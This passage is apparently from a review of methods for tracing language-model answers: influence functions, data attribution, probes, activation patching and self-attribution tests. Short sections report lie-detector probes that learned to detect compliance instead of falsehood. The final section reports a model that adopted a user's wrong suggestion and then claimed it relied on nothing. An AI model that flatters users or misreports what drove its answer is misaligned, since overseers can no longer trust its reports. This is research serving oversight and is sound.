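The curvature matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 67 million parameters, that is about 4.5 × 10^15 entries, too many to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and much later work therefore use a simplified version. A common one, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately and so ignores how parameters in different layers interact. Researchers also add a constant, called damping, to the matrix so that they can invert it.

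A more basic problem is that the derivation assumes training reached a unique lowest point of the loss. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching one. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that influence estimates agreed well with actual retraining for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks.

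They traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the procedures. Retraining starts from random parameters, while the estimate starts from the trained model. The estimate also uses damping, which keeps the parameters near their trained values. And if the model hadn't finished training, retraining can change it just by training it for longer. Errors in the calculation itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

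Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give a fairly accurate estimate of how an answer would change if one example counted for slightly less in the finished model, while the model's other predictions and parameters had to stay close to what they are. Counterfactual memorisation, by contrast, compares models trained from the start with and without an item. A sentence could affect the course of early training and still have a low influence score at the end.

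### Fifteen grammatical patterns

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, by Dai, Zhou and colleagues, is the largest test of the method on grammar. It covers the same fifteen phenomena that Patil and colleagues studied in their earlier filtering experiments. Dai, Zhou and colleagues trained five models of about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, varying only the random starting parameters.

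The answer they traced was a preference across several hundred minimal pairs from BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one pair, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is grammatical and the version ending in "herself" is not. Accuracy is no use as f because it jumps from wrong to right and has no usable gradient. The researchers instead took the margin

m = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

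and used the loss −log(1/(1 + e^(−m))). A pair with a margin of 0 gets a weight of 0.5 in the gradient of this loss, and a pair with a margin of 4 gets only 0.02, so the scores mostly reflect preferences that are still weak.

For each phenomenon, they ranked every training sentence by influence and used Patil and colleagues' filters to set aside the direct evidence. They removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained each model from the same starting parameters, with the remaining data in the same order, and tested it on new pairs.

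One control removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Another removed the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs according to BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words. The table shows average accuracy in percent for six of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon (ungrammatical form in brackets) | Full corpus | Random removed | Shared words removed | Influential removed |
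|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular and irregular plurals: "The dress (dresses) crumples" | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Determiner and noun: "Craig explored that grocery store (stores)" | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Agreement across a relative clause: "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer (suffers)" | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| "Only" with "ever": "Only (Even) Bill would ever complain" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
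| "Ever" in questions: "Should I ever join?" ("I should ever join") | 31.0 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 3.7 |
| Reconstruction: "It's herself who Karen criticized" ("who criticized Karen") | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

Removing the influential sentences lowered scores more than removing random ones for all fifteen phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those of another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3. The method had therefore not just picked sentences that are useful for learning English in general.

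Lost knowledge does not explain the scores far below 50%. A model with no preference between the two sentences would get about half the pairs right, so a score of 6.3% means the retrained models consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentence. The selection procedure could cause this, because it removes the sentences that most favour the right answer and leaves those that favour the wrong one. Similarly, removing only "entailment" examples from the one-parameter model would eventually push p below 0.5.

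A large drop doesn't show that the model had learned a rule from the missing sentences. Drops were generally largest for the phenomena the original models handled worst. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in those cases the removal may only have shifted preferences tied to BLiMP's sentence templates. The new test pairs came from the same templates as the pairs used for scoring, so testing the retrained models on naturally written pairs would help separate the two explanations.

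### Shared structure and shared words

For fourteen of the fifteen phenomena, under 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern itself. For the other phenomenon, no more than 34% did. Sentences with the pattern were more common at the very top of some rankings, making up 90 of the top 100 for sentences like "There aren't many lights darkening".

Many of the other sentences had part of the pattern's structure. One test pair contrasts "themselves" and "itself" at the end of "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate". An influential sentence for that phenomenon was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Its reflexive agrees with the subject, but it has no relative clause.

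To measure this resemblance, the researchers split each filter into its structural conditions and counted how many of them each sentence met. Across the eleven phenomena where this measure could vary, the influential sentences met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Their BM25 similarity to the test pairs was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences.

These ratios aren't on the same scale. Even the 60,000 sentences chosen for shared words scored only about two and a half times as high as random ones on BM25, so the word ratio could not have reached 4.7. The retraining results are better evidence. Removing the sentences with the most shared words barely changed the scores on most phenomena, although it lowered the score on questions with "ever" by about 10 points.

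This is evidence that the models' grammatical preferences don't come mainly from stored wording. If the models had relied on sentences that resembled the test items word for word, removing the closest matches should have hurt performance more than removing sentences with little extra overlap. But BM25 ignores word order, so it could miss a stored phrase made of common words. BLiMP's sentences are also so odd that a model is unlikely to have stored many of them, so the result may not carry over to a textbook example like "He hammered the metal flat".

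For some phenomena, "indirect" evidence also includes the same pattern with different words. One influential training sentence for "Raymond is selling this sketch" ended in "compete with those products". It counted as indirect only because "products" wasn't on the filter's list of test nouns. A model that learns from such sentences generalises to new nouns, but not from a different construction. The researchers didn't check by hand how many direct examples the filters missed.

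Shared structure doesn't rule out a shortcut either. A model could learn from the ESPN sentence that a reflexive agrees with its subject, or just that "themselves" tends to follow a plural noun. The second rule also gives the right answer for the sentence about the patients and the couch, since "patients" is plural. The score would be high whichever rule the model learned.

### When scores fail to predict retraining

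Dai and colleagues confirmed the combined effect of 60,000 sentences, but not the effect of the ESPN sentence or any other single one. A ranking can be good enough to select a large group even if the individual scores are noisy. Validation also took far more computation than any other part of the study, at about 5,700 GPU-hours compared with 190 for computing the scores.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested individual scores from methods that use the whole training run, not only the finished model. To measure an example's true effect, they repeated the run with that example left out of one update and recorded the change in loss. Earlier methods of this kind assume that the model was trained with SGD, a simple rule for updating parameters, but most current models use the more complicated AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation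 between estimated and true effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming SGD | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 10^−3 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 | 10^−5 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 × 10^−6 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 × 10^−7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A higher learning rate makes each update larger, which makes the straight-line approximation less accurate. The errors accumulate over the rest of training, so the estimates are less reliable for examples from early in the run. With a correlation of 0.28, the score is a poor guide to any single example.

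Removing a large group can fail too. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues tried to make a 160-million-parameter model less toxic. Leaving out the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Leaving out half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. Scoring short stretches of text instead, and penalising the worst of them during training, cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

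### Different methods, different documents

The choice of attribution method strongly affects where an answer appears to come from. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven models and five kinds of fine-tuning data. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, a separate text-embedding model or shared words. Rankings from gradient methods had almost no correlation with rankings from embeddings.

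They also measured a weaker kind of agreement, whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only between methods of the same type. Across types, only methods based on embeddings and methods based on shared words predicted each other's rankings correctly more than 65% of the time.

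Even these figures may overstate agreement. The test fits a separate weight for each answer, and that weight can be negative, so two methods that rank the documents in opposite orders would count as perfectly predictable from each other. This may help explain why versions of some gradient methods with and without a curvature correction predicted each other well even though their rankings barely correlated.

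Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models without the highest-ranked documents, so their study doesn't show which methods were right, but it does give a good reason not to rely on one ranking. In the examples they read, matches based on shared words often came from repeated instructions in the prompts, while other methods tended to group examples with similar kinds of response.

### Redundant documents hide one another

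Influence scores can understate the effect of a training example when other examples are enough to produce the same answer. *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that removing one example removes only the information that no other example provides.

In the one-parameter model, removing a group of six "entailment" examples leaves two examples of each kind and lowers p from 0.8 to 0.5. Removing one such example lowers p by an estimated 0.02, so adding up six of these effects predicts a drop of only 0.12. The sum misses more than half of the actual drop because each example affects p more once similar ones are gone.

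*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for how each pair of training examples jointly affects the answer. In all six tests on small models, this predicted the effect of removing groups of examples better than summing their individual effects did. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a sum near zero may come from many weak contributions or from large ones that cancel.

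Redundancy also affects how to read the grammar results. The smallest extra drop, 3.2 points, was for regular and irregular plurals, where the filter marked 11.6% of the corpus, about 280,000 sentences, as direct evidence. The models may have learned a great deal about plurals from the influential sentences, but they could learn the same thing from so many others that removing 60,000 made little difference.

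In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how many training documents stated each fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value, so they knew which documents stated each one. They checked what share of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a popular gradient method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

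Part of this fall may not be an error, because when fifty documents state the same fact, a score near zero can be correct for any one of them.

Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in the scoring. With the usual loss, each token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives the key word of a fact a probability of 0.99, this factor cuts the word's gradient to a hundredth. When the gradients are then averaged over a long document, irrelevant words can outweigh the key word. In one setting with fifty documents per fact, removing the factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents from 0.01 to 1.00.

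The change to the loss also helped in a retraining test on real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 8% when TRAK used the original loss and by 40% when it used the new one. An attribution method may therefore give a weak result because of how it computes scores, even when the documents matter.

### Stating the answer and causing it

A training document can raise the probability of the right answer without mentioning the fact, and documents that do state the fact may have little effect on the model's answer. Matlin and colleagues call the search for documents that support an answer corroborative attribution and the search for documents that caused it contributive attribution.

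Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared BM25 with their own gradient method on a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens. A typical question was which country Carleton College is in. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while the gradient method was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the right answer. Many of the passages found by the gradient method also stated the fact, but others only supported a general expectation, such as which names are common or what kind of answer a question usually has. For example, a passage about other American colleges could make "USA" more likely. The passages that stated the fact and those that raised the answer's probability overlapped more for larger models and for models trained on more text.

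Chang and colleagues measured a passage's influence on an answer by training the finished model on the passage for one more step and recording how much the answer's probability changed. This measures what the passage would add to the finished model, which can differ from what it contributed during training. If the model already learned a fact thoroughly from a passage, another step on that passage may add almost nothing. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked this kind of measure by retraining from scratch without the highest-ranked text. The results agreed with the measure, but the check covered only four outputs.

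Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that tracing a single test example favours training text that resembles it on the surface, for example by sharing words. They instead trace a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as flattery. In their experiments with harmful fine-tuning data, this method identified the examples responsible for bad behaviour at least as well as ordinary influence functions did.

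Even a correct ranking of training sentences may not show why a model gave an NLI answer. A training pair such as "The dogs ran in the park" and "The dogs ran", labelled "entailment", could raise the probability of "entailment" for the hammering item whether the model had learned what sentences mean or only to count shared words. Tracing the difference between the probability of "entailment" for "He hammered the metal flat" and for "He bought the metal flat" would be more informative. Training pairs that teach only word overlap should raise both probabilities by similar amounts and so have little effect on this difference, while pairs that teach how the two constructions differ should have a larger effect.

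## Looking for the cause inside the network

Even a correct list of influential training sentences doesn't show what the model learned from them, so researchers also examine the trained network's activations.

Researchers use three main methods to look for the cause inside a network. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, shows that the activations contain information about a property. Activation patching shows that changing a component changes the answer. Researchers use causal abstraction to support the strongest claim, that the network carries out a particular algorithm.

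In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often find a correlation and describe it as a cause. For example, a probe may predict from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, even if changing those activations would not affect the refusal.

### What a probe can learn by itself

To test whether a model distinguishes "He hammered the metal flat" from "He bought the metal flat", a researcher could record the activations at the word "flat" in many such sentences and train a probe to tell the two constructions apart. If the probe is right 95% of the time, the model may represent which construction the sentence uses. But the activations may only record which verb came earlier, and the probe itself may have learned that "hammer" goes with one label and "buy" with the other.

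Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains it with parts of speech. A probe could learn that the activations for "walk" go with the label "verb" even if the network had never computed parts of speech. To build a control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and relabels the whole dataset accordingly. They then train the same kind of probe on the random labels and calculate

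selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, and another scores 96% and 70%. Their selectivities are 5 and 26 points. The second is the better probe despite its slightly lower accuracy, because it is worse at learning arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective on parts of speech than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

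Low selectivity doesn't prove that the activations lack the property, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random labels. This 20-point gap made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments had suggested the opposite. Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn the random labels, but each label depends on the word's identity, which the activations usually contain, so the network also contributes to the score on random labels.

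High selectivity can also mislead, because random labels break the link with any spurious cue as well as with the target property. A probe that predicts entailment from word overlap would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

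A better control leaves the suspected cue in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. For the control, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, which is good evidence that they detected something besides position.

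### Lie detectors that detect something else

Probes can learn shortcuts from their training data, just as text classifiers do. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined probes from earlier work that are supposed to detect false statements from a model's activations. They identified three confounds:

- **Likelihood.** A model usually gives true statements a higher probability than false ones.
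- **Persona belief.** The character that a model is playing usually believes the same things as its default assistant persona.
- **Compliance.** Honest answers usually follow the model's instructions.

Each confound had a test set in which it pointed to the wrong answer. In another test, models played characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. In the first version, true answers came with an ordinary prompt and false ones with the character's prompt, so a probe could classify every answer correctly just by detecting the prompt. In the second, both true and false answers followed the character's prompt.

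The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false answer above every true one gets 0.

| Training data | Role-play, different prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
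| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three older probes look almost equally good on the first role-play test, but on the compliance test they all rank the answers in nearly reverse order. This suggests that they learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. The new training set combines simple facts with questions whose instructions call for a wrong answer, so truth no longer correlates with compliance or likelihood.

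The new probe's perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to remove those confounds. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is more informative because the subject matter was new, although the false answers were again more likely and more compliant than the true ones. There are probably other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on role-play with the same prompt.

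In the same way, a probe for entailment that trains only on typical MNLI items could learn to detect word overlap.

### One direction for reasoning and recall

A probe that could detect whether a model was recalling an answer or working it out would be very useful here. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed that a single direction in the activations does this. At each layer, they calculated

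r = average activation on reasoning questions − average activation on recall questions.

A typical reasoning question asks for (5 + 2) × 3, and a typical recall question asks for the capital of the United States. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, requires. The model's activations tended to lie further along the direction r for questions with higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. This direction separated reasoning questions from recall questions across subjects and languages. Hong and colleagues report that adding r to the activations improved the models' performance on reasoning tasks, which is evidence that r affects their answers.

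In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (August 2026), Nabi tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B with 200 reasoning questions and 200 recall questions. In an earlier comparison, question length alone had separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUROC 0.994). After Nabi matched the groups by length, this fell to 0.66, while a single direction in the activations still reached 1.00. But a classifier using only the questions' words reached 0.99. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so the direction could be detecting subject matter. The direction also separated the groups with an AUROC of about 0.99 at the first of the model's 28 layers, before much computation had happened.

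Nabi then compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A direction calculated from the new activations still separated the questions perfectly, but its average cosine similarity to the old direction was 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The two directions were still related, since random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. But a researcher who kept using the old direction after further training would no longer be measuring quite the same thing.

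Nabi made no causal claim, and the results don't refute the experiment in which Hong and colleagues added the direction. A more basic problem is that the labels in both studies describe the question rather than how the model answered it. A school mathematics problem counts as a reasoning question even if the model has memorised the solution. To show that r detects memorisation, researchers would have to compare activations on the same questions in models that had and had not trained on them.

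### A patching example

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original input, and the corrupt run uses a version without the feature being tested. The third run repeats one of these but replaces a single component's activation with its value from the other run.

For the hammering item, the clean premise is "He hammered the metal flat", the corrupt one is "He bought the metal flat", and the hypothesis in both is "The metal became flat". A suitable measure is the margin

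m = score for "entailment" − score for "neutral",

where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. The researcher patches one component at the word "flat", which is the same in both sentences, so any difference between the two activations there must come from the verb. These margins are invented:

| Premise | Component's activation comes from | Margin |
|---|---|---|
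| "hammered" | "hammered" (clean run) | 3.0 |
| "bought" | "bought" (corrupt run) | −1.0 |
| "bought" | "hammered" | 2.0 |
| "hammered" | "bought" | 2.6 |

The gap between the clean and corrupt runs is 4 points. Putting the "hammered" activation into the "bought" run closes 3 of them, or 75%, and changes the answer to "entailment". This test, called denoising, shows whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse test, called noising, puts the "bought" activation into the "hammered" run to show whether the component is necessary. Here it lowers the margin by only 0.4, or 10% of the gap. A researcher who tried only noising would conclude that the component hardly matters, but other components can supply the same information when it is missing.

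The example still doesn't show that the component represents the resultative meaning. It might only carry the fact that the verb was "hammered". To check this, the researcher could patch in activations from "He pounded the metal flat" and "He purchased the metal flat". If the component represents the resultative meaning, "pounded" should have the same effect as "hammered", and "purchased" the same effect as "bought". If it represents individual verbs, the new activations may have different effects.

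### Memorised answers that depend on computation

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used probes and patching to study what happens inside a model when it gives a memorised answer. Memorised and computed answers are hard to tell apart when both are correct, so the researchers made some of the training answers wrong.

Researchers trained a small model from scratch on 40,000 additions of two four-digit numbers and replaced 5% of the sums with random ones. The correct sum of 3012 and 2473 is 5485, but the training data gave 7143. Each wrong sum differed from the right one in every digit, so addition couldn't produce it. Another model learned facts about fictional people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, it had to find that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. Again, 5% of the training answers were wrong.

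By the end of training, both models had memorised nearly all the wrong answers in their training data and still answered new questions almost perfectly. They had learned the general method first. Early in training, the addition model gave the correct sums for nearly all the mislabelled items, although it had never trained on those sums. It later switched to the wrong sums it had been trained on.

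The researchers then checked whether the finished model still computed the right answers to the mislabelled items. They focused on the first digit of the sum and used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer. This method involves no training, so it can't learn to add the digits itself, as a probe might.

| First digit that the layer predicts | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
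|---|---|---|
| Correct sum | about 50% | about 0% |
| Memorised wrong sum | about 10% | about 100% |

The model had apparently made progress toward the correct sum before giving the memorised one. Given the correct first digit, it completed the sum almost perfectly. In the model that answered questions about people, a probe at layer 5 found the correct person for more than 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% for guessing.

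These results show that the correct answer was partly present, but not that the model needed the computation to recall the wrong one. To test that, the researchers removed information about the person in the middle, such as Drew. This substantially reduced the probability of the memorised answers, especially at layer 2, even though a model could in principle store the wrong answer with the question and never identify Drew. Removing the information harmed correct answers to new questions even more.

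Recall didn't depend on any single step. Switching off the components that pass along the names and relations usually damaged reasoning on new questions more than it damaged recall. Du and colleagues concluded that the model spreads each memory over several parts of the input and several intermediate results.

The researchers also compared individual neurons in the addition model before and after memorisation. One neuron was normally active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, though the correct sum is 7564. The neuron's activation for this item had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18, while its behaviour on other sums was broadly the same. Replacing neuron activations in the finished model with those from the earlier version sharply reduced recall of the memorised wrong answers but hardly affected new additions.

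A model can therefore use both memory and computation to produce an answer, rather than only one of them. The answer may still be memorised even if a probe finds the right intermediate result. Nor is memorisation ruled out if removing an intermediate result changes the answer, since the memorised answers here depended on such results.

The causal definition of memorisation still applies here. However much arithmetic the model does, it answers 7143 because that answer was in its training data, and retraining it without the item would show this. For the hammering item, a model could work out that the metal became flat, then use that result to retrieve a stored label.

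The experiment has limits. The models had only four and eight layers and didn't write out their reasoning. They also learned the general method before they memorised the exceptions, but Du and colleagues mention other cases where memorisation comes first. A model may also store correct answers differently from the exceptions, because it doesn't have to override its own computation to give them.

### Different neurons, same change in the answer

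Even when patching some neurons changes an answer, patching others might have changed it too. In a demonstration published by the AI company Goodfire, Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. After researchers removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", the main character. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), Yavuz studied how many neurons such a change requires in three smaller models, using similar two-step questions. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

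| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the 12 neurons reversed the model's preference | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Same, with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons needed for the *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Reversed questions with two separate groups that were each enough | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Often, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model had initially preferred the correct answer only slightly, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "slightly" after seeing some of the data. A successful patch therefore shows that a group of neurons is enough to change the answer, but not that the model has a single "Simba circuit".

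Part of the effect came from disrupting the correct answer rather than from supplying "Simba". Activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the preference for the correct answer, typically by 85% to 92% of the amount needed to reverse it.

How researchers switch off a neuron also matters. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries, the preference hardly changed, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model needed a roughly constant signal from them, and there was no sign that they carried anything specific to Paris or Stockholm. Zeroing alone had made them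 appear to hold information about capitals.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Setting a neuron to zero tests whether the model needs that neuron's usual signal, while replacing the neuron's activation tests whether it matters that the signal came from this input. The second test is more useful for finding the cause of a particular label. Random neurons are not a sufficient control.

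### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce most of a model's performance on a task. Makou and colleagues argue that finding several circuits for one task doesn't necessarily mean the model has several ways of doing it.

Researchers studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models in the open Pythia family. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared on average 37% of their combined connections. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency produced circuits that shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search procedure, and the low overlap is weak evidence of separate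 mechanisms for common and rare words.

The circuits were also largely interchangeable. In the largest model, connections that appeared in the circuits for only one group of words improved performance on the other groups 97% as much as on that group. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

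Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect different mechanisms. They trained small models to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue and to give a memorised answer when given another. In six of these models, switching off components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network, and the method correctly found circuits with different functions. So researchers can sometimes separate recall from copying inside a network. But these models had learned two clearly separate rules, whereas the memorised answers in *Reason to Rote* relied on the models' mechanisms for reasoning.

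The results cover simple tasks and models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and they don't show that the separate groups of neurons in Yavuz's experiments share a mechanism. They do suggest that comparing how circuits respond to changes in the input is a better test than comparing lists of their components. If two circuits for the hammering item both stop supporting "entailment" when "hammered" becomes "bought", and both keep supporting it when the sentences no longer share words, it hardly matters to an explanation of the label that the circuits contain different neurons. The difference would matter if one of them responded only to shared words.

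### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm and a mapping between its variables and parts of the network. An algorithm for the hammering item might first determine whether the adjective describes a result and then choose the label. The researcher changes the result of the first step in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network by inserting activations from another sentence, and checks whether the two give the same answer. The share of tests on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. If it is high, researchers may conclude that the network carries out the algorithm.

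The result depends on what kinds of mapping researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complex mapping can match any network to any algorithm for the task it performs. One assumption is that each layer's activations preserve all the information in the input. A flexible enough mapping can then compute the algorithm's variables from that information, even if the network never computes them.

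This also happens in practice. In one test, Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm first identifies the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With a complex mapping, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task.

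Some items get the same label whether an algorithm interprets the construction or counts shared words. On those items, an unrestricted mapping could match a network equally well to either kind of algorithm. Probes have the same problem, since a powerful probe can do the computation that the researcher hopes to find in the network.

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training, so they distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. But a linear mapping would miss any property that the network represents in a more complicated way, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be. The theorem also guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that one learned from limited data will work on new inputs.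 A match would be more convincing if the mapping also worked on new kinds of sentence and matched better than the best mapping for an untrained network.

### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should say what their causal claims assume. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind activation patching:

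- The components under test account for all the routes by which the input affects the answer.
- Patching doesn't activate a backup route that is normally inactive.
- The measure, such as the margin between two labels, reflects the property of interest.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight treated a good test score at least partly as proof of the causal claim. The ten papers were not a random sample. Lin and Liu also report finding no such section in a larger check of 30 papers, but the checkers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have known whether the full texts had one.

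Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they used, and the other explanations that would produce the same results. For the invented patching example, a researcher might write: "Replacing this component's activation at 'flat' with its value from the 'bought' sentence lowers the margin for 'entailment' by 0.4. We tested one pair of verbs, so the component may represent the construction or only the verb."

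## Asking the model what its answer depended on

Activation patching requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Anyone can ask such a model why it chose a label, but the explanation is another output of the same network and can have different causes from the label. Textbooks explain sentences like "He hammered the metal flat", so a model could describe the resultative correctly even if it chose "entailment" because of the shared words.

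An explanation is still useful because it implies a prediction that a researcher can test. If the model answered "entailment" because the hammering made the metal flat, its answer should change when the researcher replaces "hammered" with "bought".

### Removing a suggestion

This check is easiest for information in the prompt, because a researcher can delete it and ask the question again. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify when a user's suggestion changed their answer. The paper defines this ability, self-attribution, as naming a piece of supplied information when, and only when, the answer depends on it.

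In one example, a user asked a small model which character Patrick Duffy played in the television series *Dallas* and suggested J.R. Ewing. The model agreed. In four runs without the suggestion, it correctly answered Bobby Ewing every time. The suggestion had clearly changed the answer, yet the model wrote that it had relied on nothing it was given.

The removal test compares the answer given with the suggestion to four answers given without it:

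- The suggestion is influential if the model gives the suggested answer with it, and at most one of the four other runs gives that answer.
- It is non-influential if the model gives a different answer, or if at least three of the four runs give the suggested answer anyway.
- The researchers leave out cases in which the model adopts the suggestion and exactly two of the four runs agree with it.

Every prompt told the model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none". The score is

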